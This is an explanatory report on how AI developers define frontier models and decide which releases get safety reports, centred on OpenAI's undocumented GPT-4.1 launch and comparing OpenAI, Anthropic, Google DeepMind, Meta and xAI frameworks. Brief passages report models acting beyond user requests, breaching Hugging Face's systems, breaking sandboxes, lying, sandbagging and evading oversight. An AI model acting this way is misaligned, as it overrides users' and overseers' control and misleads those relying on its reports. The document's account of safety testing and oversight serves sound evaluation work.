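# Which AI models count as frontier, and which releases get a safety report

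## What a frontier model is and what a safety report contains

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, described it as "not a frontier model", and published no safety report for it. Whether such a decision is reasonable depends on what a frontier model is, and how much it matters depends on what the report would have told the public.

In ordinary use, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. A general-purpose model can write, program, answer questions and do many other tasks, whereas older AI models did a single job. A safety report is a document the developer publishes with a model, describing the dangers it tested for, the results, and the safeguards it put in place. Companies usually call these documents model cards or system cards; a system card also covers the product built around the model.

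The ordinary meaning of "frontier" is too vague to settle disputed cases, and there is no standard definition. Some definitions are based on how a model compares with its rivals, and others on the amount of computation used to train it or on whether it reaches a set level of ability.

### Comparison with the best models of the day

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The commitments, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes them, cover highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read strictly, this excludes a model even slightly weaker than the leader. The definition also doesn't specify a benchmark for the comparison.

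The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, defines a frontier model in *Our mission* as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". A model can qualify based on ordinary performance benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. The Forum wrote this definition to decide who may join, and deliberately made it broader than the current state of the art to include more companies.

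*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of AI developers, uses a similar test. It counts as frontier the models and systems whose performance on a broad set of general benchmarks is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". It describes the main difference as its inclusion of whole systems as well as models.

Under these wordings, a company could truthfully say either that a model is frontier or that it isn't. Suppose the best model on wide release a year ago scored 50 on some broad set of tests, the best model today scores 70, and a company now releases a cheaper model that scores 60. The new model is not frontier by the Seoul wording, because it does not match the current leader. The Forum's wording does include it, because it beats every model that is a year old, and Brundage and colleagues would also count it.

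The two answers differ more when progress is fast. Brundage and colleagues note that very few systems would meet a one-year test if general capability scores rose more slowly, and that more would if scores rose faster. They also concede that their definition would miss a model that scores poorly on general benchmarks but is dangerous in one field, as a model trained on specialised scientific data might be. One remedy they consider is to set several thresholds and count a model as frontier if it meets any of them.

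### Training compute

A compute definition replaces the comparison with a number. Training compute is the quantity of arithmetic that a developer's computers perform while training a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For a standard language model, engineers estimate the main training run with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That model would exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but not California's of 10^26.

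This calculation is attractive because a developer can do it before training starts, without testing the finished model. Brundage and colleagues prefer to look at capability, but they accept that imperfect proxies are "often easier to administer and communicate" and can be more predictable for regulated companies.

But compute is an input, and it is now less closely related to ability. Early rules, they point out, looked at pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns from a mass of text. Two other uses of compute have since become more important. Reinforcement learning is a later phase of training that rewards the model for good results. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses when it answers a question, which a developer can increase to get better answers. The formula above counts neither, so two models with the same pre-training figure can differ a good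 deal in what they can do.

### Level of capability

Under a capability definition, a model counts as frontier if it reaches a fixed level of ability or danger, regardless of what rival models can do. The United States government defines one class of frontier models by a classified threshold of hacking ability. Companies use capability levels mainly to decide which safeguards a model needs. For example, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out two levels in OpenAI's safety framework, the company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while Critical capability could introduce unprecedented new ones. OpenAI applied the levels to three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

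To place a model on such a scale, the developer needs capability evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives a good picture of how they work and where they run out. OpenAI defines High capability in cybersecurity as the removal of existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It tested GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in three ways:

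- In "capture the flag" contests, the model received a Linux computer with standard hacking tools and had to break into a program to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI ran each challenge sixteen times.
- On CVE-Bench, a public benchmark, the model had to find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing their source code. It scored 90%, against 87% for its predecessor.
- In the Cyber Range, OpenAI's own test, the model had to carry an operation through many steps across a simulated network.

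GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three. OpenAI considers passing necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. The contests follow scripted attack paths, the web benchmark covers only one kind of software, and the simulated network lacks the defenders and monitoring of a hardened target. The company wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but would treat it as High because it could not rule that out. So even with a capability definition, the developer still has to judge which level the test scores support.

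Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. A model that refuses to answer a question about viruses can look as if it does not know the answer, so OpenAI counts refusals in its biology tests as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Different definitions of "frontier" can give different counts of frontier models within a single launch. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, calls Astra "our new frontier model" and Sol the company's efficient model for everyday work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog review of the system card, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The launch therefore includes one frontier model according to OpenAI's marketing, but two under a rule based on the Critical cybersecurity threshold.

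### The parts of a safety report

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, is a typical full report. It covers three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest.

Capability evaluations are one part of a safety report. In cybersecurity tests, Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by themselves. OpenAI shows how performance changes with reasoning effort (how long the model thinks), because a single score would not show how much a model gains from more thinking.

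Tests of behaviour measure what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. OpenAI gave the models difficult conversations without the finished product's filters and counted the replies that broke its rules. For Sol, it also simulated the launch. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and used an automatic grader to label the results. From this it forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy, and that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. In programming tasks, the GPT-5.6 models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, though the rate was still low. An outsider could not easily have produced these unflattering findings, since the simulation relied on private conversations.

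OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates* explains that the company measures safe behaviour at the lowest reasoning setting, where most use takes place, and capability at the highest, to get an upper bound. A reader who compared the two sets of scores without knowing this would misread them.

The part on safeguards describes how the developer tries to prevent users from misusing a model's dangerous abilities. For GPT-5.6, the safeguards include training the models to refuse, classifiers that monitor Sol's and Terra's output as it is generated and can stop an answer midway, and systems that look for suspicious patterns across many conversations. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive biological and hacking abilities for users it trusts. It says that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and acknowledges that they also hinder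 harmless users.

Outside testing is the part of a safety report that relies least on the developer's word. OpenAI reports that external testers helped look for gaps in the safeguards. Developers sometimes name the testers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR (a non-profit that measures AI capabilities) as organisations that tested Anthropic's model before release. Outside testers are not necessarily wholly independent, however. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers take part voluntarily and keep considerable leverage over the terms, and that testers who want access to the next model may feel pressure to soften what they publish.

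The last component is the company's assessment of the model against its own framework. OpenAI decided to treat all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. It found that none reached High in AI self-improvement or Critical in cybersecurity. These findings determine which safeguards apply, and publishing them gives critics specific claims to dispute. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's judgement that its new model had not crossed the company's second biology threshold. He rejected its judgement on one of the autonomy thresholds, citing an estimate by METR that AI had made Anthropic's research about 1.9 times faster. His objection is also open to dispute, because the estimate concerned a different internal model, which he considers reasonably close in capability.

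The GPT-5.6 card's account of training describes in general terms where the data came from and how OpenAI filtered it, but does not give the amount of compute in FLOP.

### Full cards, addenda and pages of scores

Not every safety report has all these parts. An addendum updates an earlier card without repeating the rest of it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) runs to four pages, mostly new scores on forbidden content, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) and images. Some scores got worse. In the harassment test, the share of acceptable replies fell from 0.815 for the previous Thinking model to 0.747 for the new one. OpenAI refers readers to the GPT-5 card for the models' safeguards. It concludes in one sentence that the models had no plausible chance of reaching High on hacking or AI self-improvement, and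 gives no scores that would let a reader check this.

An addendum may be adequate for a small update, but an update covered by an addendum isn't necessarily small. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed GPT-6.1 Terra under an addendum to the card for GPT-6 Astra, so a model with its own name and version number can be released without its own card.

A page of scores contains even less. OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub, launched in May 2025, lets readers compare several models' results on tests for problems such as harmful content, jailbreaks and false statements. But a page like this includes no finding on whether a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards.

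A developer may publish a full card even for a model that it does not think advances the frontier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states that the model "does not advance our capability frontier". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. Anthropic still tested both models against its safety framework before release and published the results. A report can therefore be feasible and useful even for a weaker model, though a company may have other reasons to skip it.

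### How the practice arose

*Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, was the first proposal for such documents. It suggested that developers publish a short card with each machine-learning model of any kind, not just the most advanced ones, stating what the model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. Mitchell and her colleagues were worried about bias and misapplication, for example a face-recognition model that failed more often on darker skin.

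OpenAI expanded the idea into a longer document that focused more on dangers. Its system card for GPT-4, published with the model in March 2023, described how outside experts had tested the model before release. One group, from which METR later grew, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources on its own.

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made this practice a commitment to the White House. They agreed to publish reports on significant new public releases, including the safety evaluations they had run and the model's important limitations. Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. They did not make clear what should happen as the frontier moved. If the threshold stayed at the 2023 models,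 almost every large model of 2026 would be in scope. If it moved with the field, only a model more powerful than all others would be, and a company could release many slightly weaker models without having to report on any of them.

The Seoul commitments of the following year widened the scope slightly, to include models that match the best as well as those that exceed them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records that further organisations joined later. The promises also changed. According to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024), signatories that had not yet published frameworks would do so, describing which levels of risk they considered intolerable and how they would stay below them. In the most extreme case they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised some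 public transparency about how they put the frameworks into practice, but not a separate report for each model, which left each company to write its own rule for when a report is due.

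## How companies decide which releases get a safety report

The Seoul signatories each wrote their own rules, so one company could have to publish a safety report for a release when another would not. A company must decide whether to test a release for dangerous capabilities, and then whether to publish the results. Its rules for publishing can be less strict than its rules for testing, as OpenAI's are.

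### What OpenAI has to test

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing Safeguards Report already covers the corresponding risks. The thresholds are OpenAI's High and Critical levels in its three areas of risk. A Safeguards Report, written for the company's own decision-makers, lists the ways a deployment could cause severe harm, the protections against each, and the risk that remains. OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

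OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that the framework covers:

- every frontier model it plans to release outside the company;
- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks by taking actions itself) that substantially raises the capability frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff use it;
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, if the change makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable;
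- an incremental update or distilled model whose capability rises significantly and unexpectedly.

OpenAI explains "frontier model" only by naming two of its models of the time, o1 and o3, so the first example can be less strict than the word "every" suggests. If the company decides that a model isn't frontier, as it did with GPT-4.1 that same month, the model is covered only if it has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold or fits one of the other examples.

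Because of the exception for existing Safeguards Reports, OpenAI's general rule may not cover a model that is dangerous by the company's own standard if the danger is not new. Suppose one model reaches High in biology and OpenAI writes a report on its safeguards. If a second model is just as capable in biology and has the same safeguards, the general rule does not require a new assessment of its biological risk. The exception saves OpenAI from repeating work, and the company expects most deployments to need few new safeguards.

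If OpenAI's own forecasts suggest that a model still in development could pose a severe risk before release, the company chooses a checkpoint (a saved version of the unfinished model) to assess.

### Updates, smaller versions and new forms of access

Most releases are based on existing models. Developers may distil a large model by training a smaller one to imitate it, fine-tune a model by training it further on selected examples, or quantize it by storing its numbers less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. If the original model did not cross a High threshold, OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for these versions unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly.

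That presumption applied broadly in April 2025, when OpenAI described even its most advanced models as not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and hacking. It now applies much less widely, because OpenAI has treated its main models as High in biology and chemistry since GPT-5. A distilled GPT-5 or GPT-5.6 therefore does not qualify.

The rule for updates is partly circular. OpenAI must assess an update if its capability has risen unexpectedly, but finding that out requires some kind of test. In practice the company does run tests first. Whether the framework applies depends on whether a model has a "plausible chance" of reaching High, and OpenAI used evaluations of nearly finished versions to conclude that the GPT-5.1 models had no such chance in two of the areas.

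A model can also need a new assessment even if it hasn't changed. The framework's examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the model), and adding significant features. A customer who can retrain a model may be able to remove its refusals, and a developer that has released the weights can no longer cut off a user who misuses them. OpenAI therefore matches its tests to the planned access. For example, if it will release the weights, the testers should fine-tune the model to see what an attacker could get it to do.

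### Who decides at OpenAI

In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a model. Every covered model then goes through automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. Each test has a preset score that indicates a model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the group.

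The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may include laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators. It treats the test scores as evidence and makes an overall judgement. If safeguards are necessary, it also reviews the Safeguards Report and recommends whether to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

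Outside evaluators take part if they are available and OpenAI thinks the deployment warrants it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, notes that in the previous version OpenAI had said qualified third parties would audit its results. The critic considers the new wording weaker, but more honest because OpenAI had ignored the earlier commitment. The critic also expects the company to do whatever its leadership wants, and doubts that the advisory group or the board could successfully object. This is a prediction, but the published procedure doesn't rule it out, because the group only advises on deployment.

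### What OpenAI has promised to publish

OpenAI promises to release information about its findings for "major deployments", but sets no deadline and does not say that these are the same deployments it has to test. The information will include the scope of testing, capability evaluations in each of the three areas, the reasons for the decision to deploy, and anything else about the model that was decisive. For a model above High, OpenAI will also describe the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety.

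In the blog post that introduced the framework, OpenAI worded the promise differently, saying it would continue to publish its findings "with each frontier model release", as it had for GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. This wording does imply that the findings will come out at release. The list is also broader than "frontier" suggests, because o3-mini was a small, cheap model and Operator and deep research were products built on models. Going by the list, a capable mid-range model would normally get a report, but under the wording alone OpenAI could leave one out by saying that the model wasn't frontier or that its release wasn't major.

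The promise covers only the three areas with thresholds. OpenAI also studies other abilities, such as acting for long periods without human direction (long-range autonomy), replicating without permission, and deliberately underperforming in tests. It plans to share summaries of this work "where feasible". The critic points out that long-range autonomy may be the ability that determines whether a model needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour. The framework is unclear on that point, and its wording was later disputed in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex.

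OpenAI also committed to disclose when it lowers its safeguards in response to a rival. It may lower them if the rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but only if it publicly acknowledges the change and keeps its protections stronger than the rival's.

### A second framework, written for the law

Since May 2026 OpenAI has had a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In its 28 May announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation for managing the most serious risks, so the new document supplements the old one.

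The two frameworks select models differently. The Governance Framework covers models that meet California's definition of a frontier model or the EU's definition of a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Both definitions depend on training compute, so a model that meets either one is covered even if OpenAI describes it as an everyday model. The framework applies mainly to models released outside the company. It covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

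It also covers smaller disasters, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage, while the Preparedness Framework's threshold for deaths is in the thousands. It adds a risk category for harmful manipulation, such as election interference. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. In cybersecurity and biology, the upper tiers repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical definitions almost word for word, so one set of tests can serve both frameworks.

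For each covered model, OpenAI records its assessment in a Safety and Security Model Report, known under California's law as a transparency report. It also publishes details in a system card "or in other reporting when a model launches". This commitment is firmer about timing than the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI can still choose the form of the public document.

The rules on updates are more detailed. For models subject to EU law, OpenAI will revise the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Further training might have changed what the model can do, new uses might have made it riskier, or a serious incident might have occurred. For its most capable frontier models, the company also decides every six months whether a revision is due. It will not consider one necessary if:

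- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update;
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month; or
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code.

The six-month check only requires a company to consider an update, so it may change nothing. It may also have little effect when models are replaced as quickly as they were in 2026. OpenAI published a full card for GPT-5.5 in April, another for GPT-5.6 in July, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, with GPT-6 Astra in between. A flagship model replaced within four months will often no longer be among the most capable by its first check.

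Between full assessments, OpenAI may run lighter tests, for instance when it releases an updated model, to see whether more safeguards or a new report are needed. The framework makes these tests optional and doesn't separately require OpenAI to publish the results.

OpenAI OpCo LLC is legally responsible for compliance in the United States, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible in the EU, where its board oversees the risks. If OpenAI materially changes the framework, it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

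### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models are approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined there, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, which also reported that much of the text dates back to 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. An OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and there was early evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

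A finished rewrite seems not to have appeared by the end of November, and OpenAI's determinations that month still relied on the existing thresholds. According to the GPT-6.2 card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Astra was the first model OpenAI had deployed externally that reached High in AI self-improvement, while Sol did not reach that level. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, a Polish news report, quotes OpenAI's rating of the version of GPT-6.2 that went into ChatGPT on 23 November, which was Critical in cybersecurity and High in the other two areas under the Preparedness Framework.

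Because of the delay, OpenAI has set out its safeguards for a Critical model, the framework's most serious case, in a launch document, which it can change more easily than a standing policy. In April 2025, the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. The framework also called for a halt to further development of a Critical model until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. It wrote that, with the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It described the safeguards such a model requires in the same post.

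Later posts suggest that the new rules will apply earlier in a model's development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

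OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Under the firmer 2025 framework, the group receives a Capabilities Report for every covered model. However, the 2026 document is a blog post and may have summarised the procedure loosely.

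Reviews at these earlier stages do not automatically produce a public report. Some information about earlier stages comes out at launch, such as the section on internal deployment in the GPT-6.2 card. But a model that never launches has no launch report, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

### Anthropic and the effective-compute rule

Anthropic at first tied its assessments to a measurable amount of progress. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. Effective compute adjusts raw training compute for better methods:

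effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency here is relative to an earlier method. If a developer doubles its training compute and finds a method that gets the same result with half the compute, effective compute rises fourfold (2 × 2).

OpenAI had a similar rule. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for new evaluations after effective compute more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. The 2025 version replaced this rule with the "plausible chance" test.

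In October 2024 Anthropic changed the comparison, requiring a comprehensive assessment for any model "notably more capable" than the last model that had received one. Anthropic defined this as a fourfold rise in effective compute, judged by automated tests in risky fields, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements. It measured these improvements in months because they are hard to express as compute. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also order an assessment at any time.

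The fourfold figure was less objective than it looked, because effective compute cannot be measured directly. The developer has to estimate how efficient its methods are, usually from its own unpublished experiments, so an outsider could not easily tell whether a model was at 3.5 or 4.5 times. The shift towards reinforcement learning and longer thinking made the estimate even harder.

Anthropic's rewritten policy, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 and relies on regular reporting instead. Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has launched a model, that covers its models, the threats and its safeguards together. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it explains, for instance in that model's system card, whether the model changes the earlier analysis. The designation of any single model therefore matters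 less, but Anthropic still has to judge whether a model is "significantly" more capable.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, also used effective compute. The company aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under later versions, it regularly tests its most powerful models, using alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company's term for a dangerous ability. Google publishes model cards for its Gemini models, and with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 it published a separate report on the framework tests.

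Under its Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, Meta assesses how much a model would help someone cause particular catastrophes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. If a model would help significantly, Meta classes it as high risk and does not release it. If the model would uniquely enable the catastrophe, Meta stops development. These rules govern release, but on what it would publish about its models, Meta wrote only that it planned to continue sharing information through documents such as model cards and research papers.

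xAI put numbers in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. A model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information, such as help with biological weapons, and should lie in fewer than half of the cases in a public honesty test called MASK. An outsider can check compliance with a numerical limit if xAI publishes the scores. But the first limit measures how well the model refuses, so a very capable model with good refusals could pass it.

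Leading Chinese developers usually publish a technical report with a new model, and often release its weights too. The report describes the model's architecture, training and benchmark scores, but often contains little about dangerous capabilities. One exception is DeepSeek, which added a safety evaluation to the version of its R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025.

These reports are more informative about training compute than American system cards. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model gives 37 billion active parameters (those the model uses for each token) and 14.8 trillion training tokens. With these figures, the formula for training compute gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Readers can't do the same calculation from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card.

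The table summarises the companies' own rules, with the date of each version. California and the EU can require more.

| Developer and framework | Trigger for assessment | Decision-maker | Document owed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Plausible chance of reaching a High or Critical threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report covers the risk | Safety Advisory Group on scope; company leadership on deployment | Findings for "major deployments" | None in the framework |
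| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Model meets California's or the EU's legal definition | OpenAI OpCo LLC or OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for compliance | Model Report; details in a system card or other reporting | At launch; update check every six months |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Regular schedule, or release of a significantly more capable model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk Report; analysis in the system card or similar | Every three to six months; at launch |
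| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Regular tests for approach to a critical capability level | Internal governance bodies | Model card, by practice | No fixed date |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Possible contribution to a listed catastrophe | Senior management | Model cards and papers mentioned, none required for each release | No fixed date |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Test scores against fixed limits | xAI itself | Model card, by practice | No fixed date |

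### What each trigger compares

A trigger that compares a model only with its immediate predecessor can miss gradual change. Suppose the rule requires an assessment at a fourfold increase in effective compute, and a developer makes four releases in a row, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. None of them would trigger an assessment under that comparison, but the increases since the last fully assessed model are 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and 5.1 times, so the fourth release needs one if the rule measures from that model.

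OpenAI's rule for incremental updates is based on whether capability rises unexpectedly, which in practice means a rise over the model being updated. Its GPT-5.1 addendum likewise compares the new models mainly with GPT-5. Anthropic's 2024 rule used the last fully assessed model as its baseline, which prevented small gains from adding up unnoticed over several updates. OpenAI's Governance Framework similarly measures changes in capability since the last update of the Model Report.

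A fixed danger level also avoids the problem, because rivals' progress doesn't change whether a model meets it. OpenAI defines High biological capability by how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021. It defines High self-improvement by comparison with its own researchers' work in 2024. OpenAI's main thresholds, Google DeepMind's critical levels and Meta's catastrophes are all of this type.

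But a fixed level must be precise to constrain anyone. The critic of OpenAI's framework notes that OpenAI does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices to make a weapon, or all of them, to meet the biological threshold. OpenAI also has no level above Critical, and both GPT-6.2 models are already Critical in cybersecurity, so a later model could be much better at hacking without crossing another threshold. If OpenAI judged that its existing Safeguards Report still dealt with the risk, the general rule would not require a new assessment for that improvement, though the rule for frontier models would still apply to a new flagship.

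### Previews, experimental releases and addenda

The label on a release can affect what a company publishes and when. OpenAI's testing rule covers frontier models that the company plans to deploy externally, with no exception for previews. This is sensible, because people outside the company can misuse a preview too. OpenAI has a fairly good record of publishing findings for previews. GPT-4.5 and Operator launched as "research previews", and both appear in its list of published findings. It also published the GPT-5.6 card while only a limited group had access to the model, so readers could examine the card before the general release. Mowshowitz's review *GPT-5.6* describes the limited group as users whom the White House had specifically approved.

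Labeling a release "experimental" can delay its safety report. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro under that label and said the model card would follow when the model became generally available. A company that ties its report to general availability can give many people access to a model before the report is due, and it controls how long the experimental stage lasts.

An addendum supplements an earlier document, but addenda vary in how much they cover. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October for GPT-6.1 Terra, covers far more than the short one for GPT-5.1. It has sections on training data, jailbreaks, health advice, false statements, deception of users, and whether the model respects warnings, among others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, covers much the same topics but is labeled "October 2026 update". For comparison,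 OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a full suite of tests before release, targeted attempts by experts to bring out dangerous biological and hacking abilities, and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. The Preparedness Framework's publication rule does not specify when a model needs a full card rather than an addendum.

An addendum can also arrive late. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI says the change reduced undesirable responses by 65–80%, but it didn't publish its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) until 27 October, when users had already been talking to the new version for 24 days.

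## GPT-4.1 and other releases with a missing or late report

OpenAI published the GPT-5 addendum after a 24-day wait, one of several delays in 2025, but it decided that GPT-4.1 did not require a report.

### The release of GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, on 14 April 2025 without a system card. At first only developers could use them, through the company's API (the interface that lets other software send requests to a model). The launch post, *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API*, gave prices, customers' experiences and a long appendix of benchmark scores. It described GPT-4.1 as "a leading model for coding" and recommended the new models for building agents.

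The next day, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", so OpenAI would not publish a separate system card. Two critics objected in the same news report. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that system cards are AI companies' main tool for telling the public what safety testing they have done. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the policy group Secure AI Project, argued that the model's better performance made a report more important, because a more sophisticated model can pose a higher risk.

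Later that month, a reporter asked OpenAI to clarify its policy. According to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, a spokesperson pointed to the new Preparedness Framework, with its "plausible chance" rule, and to a 2023 blog post. The post limited the company's commitments to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, the same limit as in that year's White House commitments.

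The first justification is odd because the framework is dated 15 April, the day after the release. The dates also don't support CyberScoop's description of GPT-4.1 as the first model since OpenAI changed its testing policy, and OpenAI calls the launch of o3 and o4-mini on 16 April its first under the new version. On 14 April the company still had its 2023 framework, which called for new tests when effective compute more than doubled. OpenAI hasn't published an effective-compute figure for GPT-4.1, so outsiders can't tell whether the old rule required tests. The passage the spokesperson cited also concerns what OpenAI must assess and doesn't cover publication.

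Adler made a second objection, on X, about fine-tuned models. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI had published safety reports for earlier models of this kind. The 2025 framework dropped a commitment to test fine-tuned models. Adler accepted that people can disagree about whether such tests are needed, and he thought it better for OpenAI to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it. But he wanted the company to be clearer that it had backed off from this one.

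### The move into ChatGPT

OpenAI had announced in April that GPT-4.1 would be available only through the API. On 14 May, it added the model to ChatGPT for Plus, Pro and Team subscribers. GPT-4.1 mini became the default small model for all users, including those on the free plan, as eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) reported. OpenAI still didn't publish a system card, even though GPT-4.1 was now a consumer product.

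Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why in a series of posts on X. Windows Report's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT but drops an older model* quotes him as writing that GPT-4.1 had no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as sound) or ways of interacting with it, and "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence". He concluded that the safety considerations, though substantial, were different from those for a frontier model.

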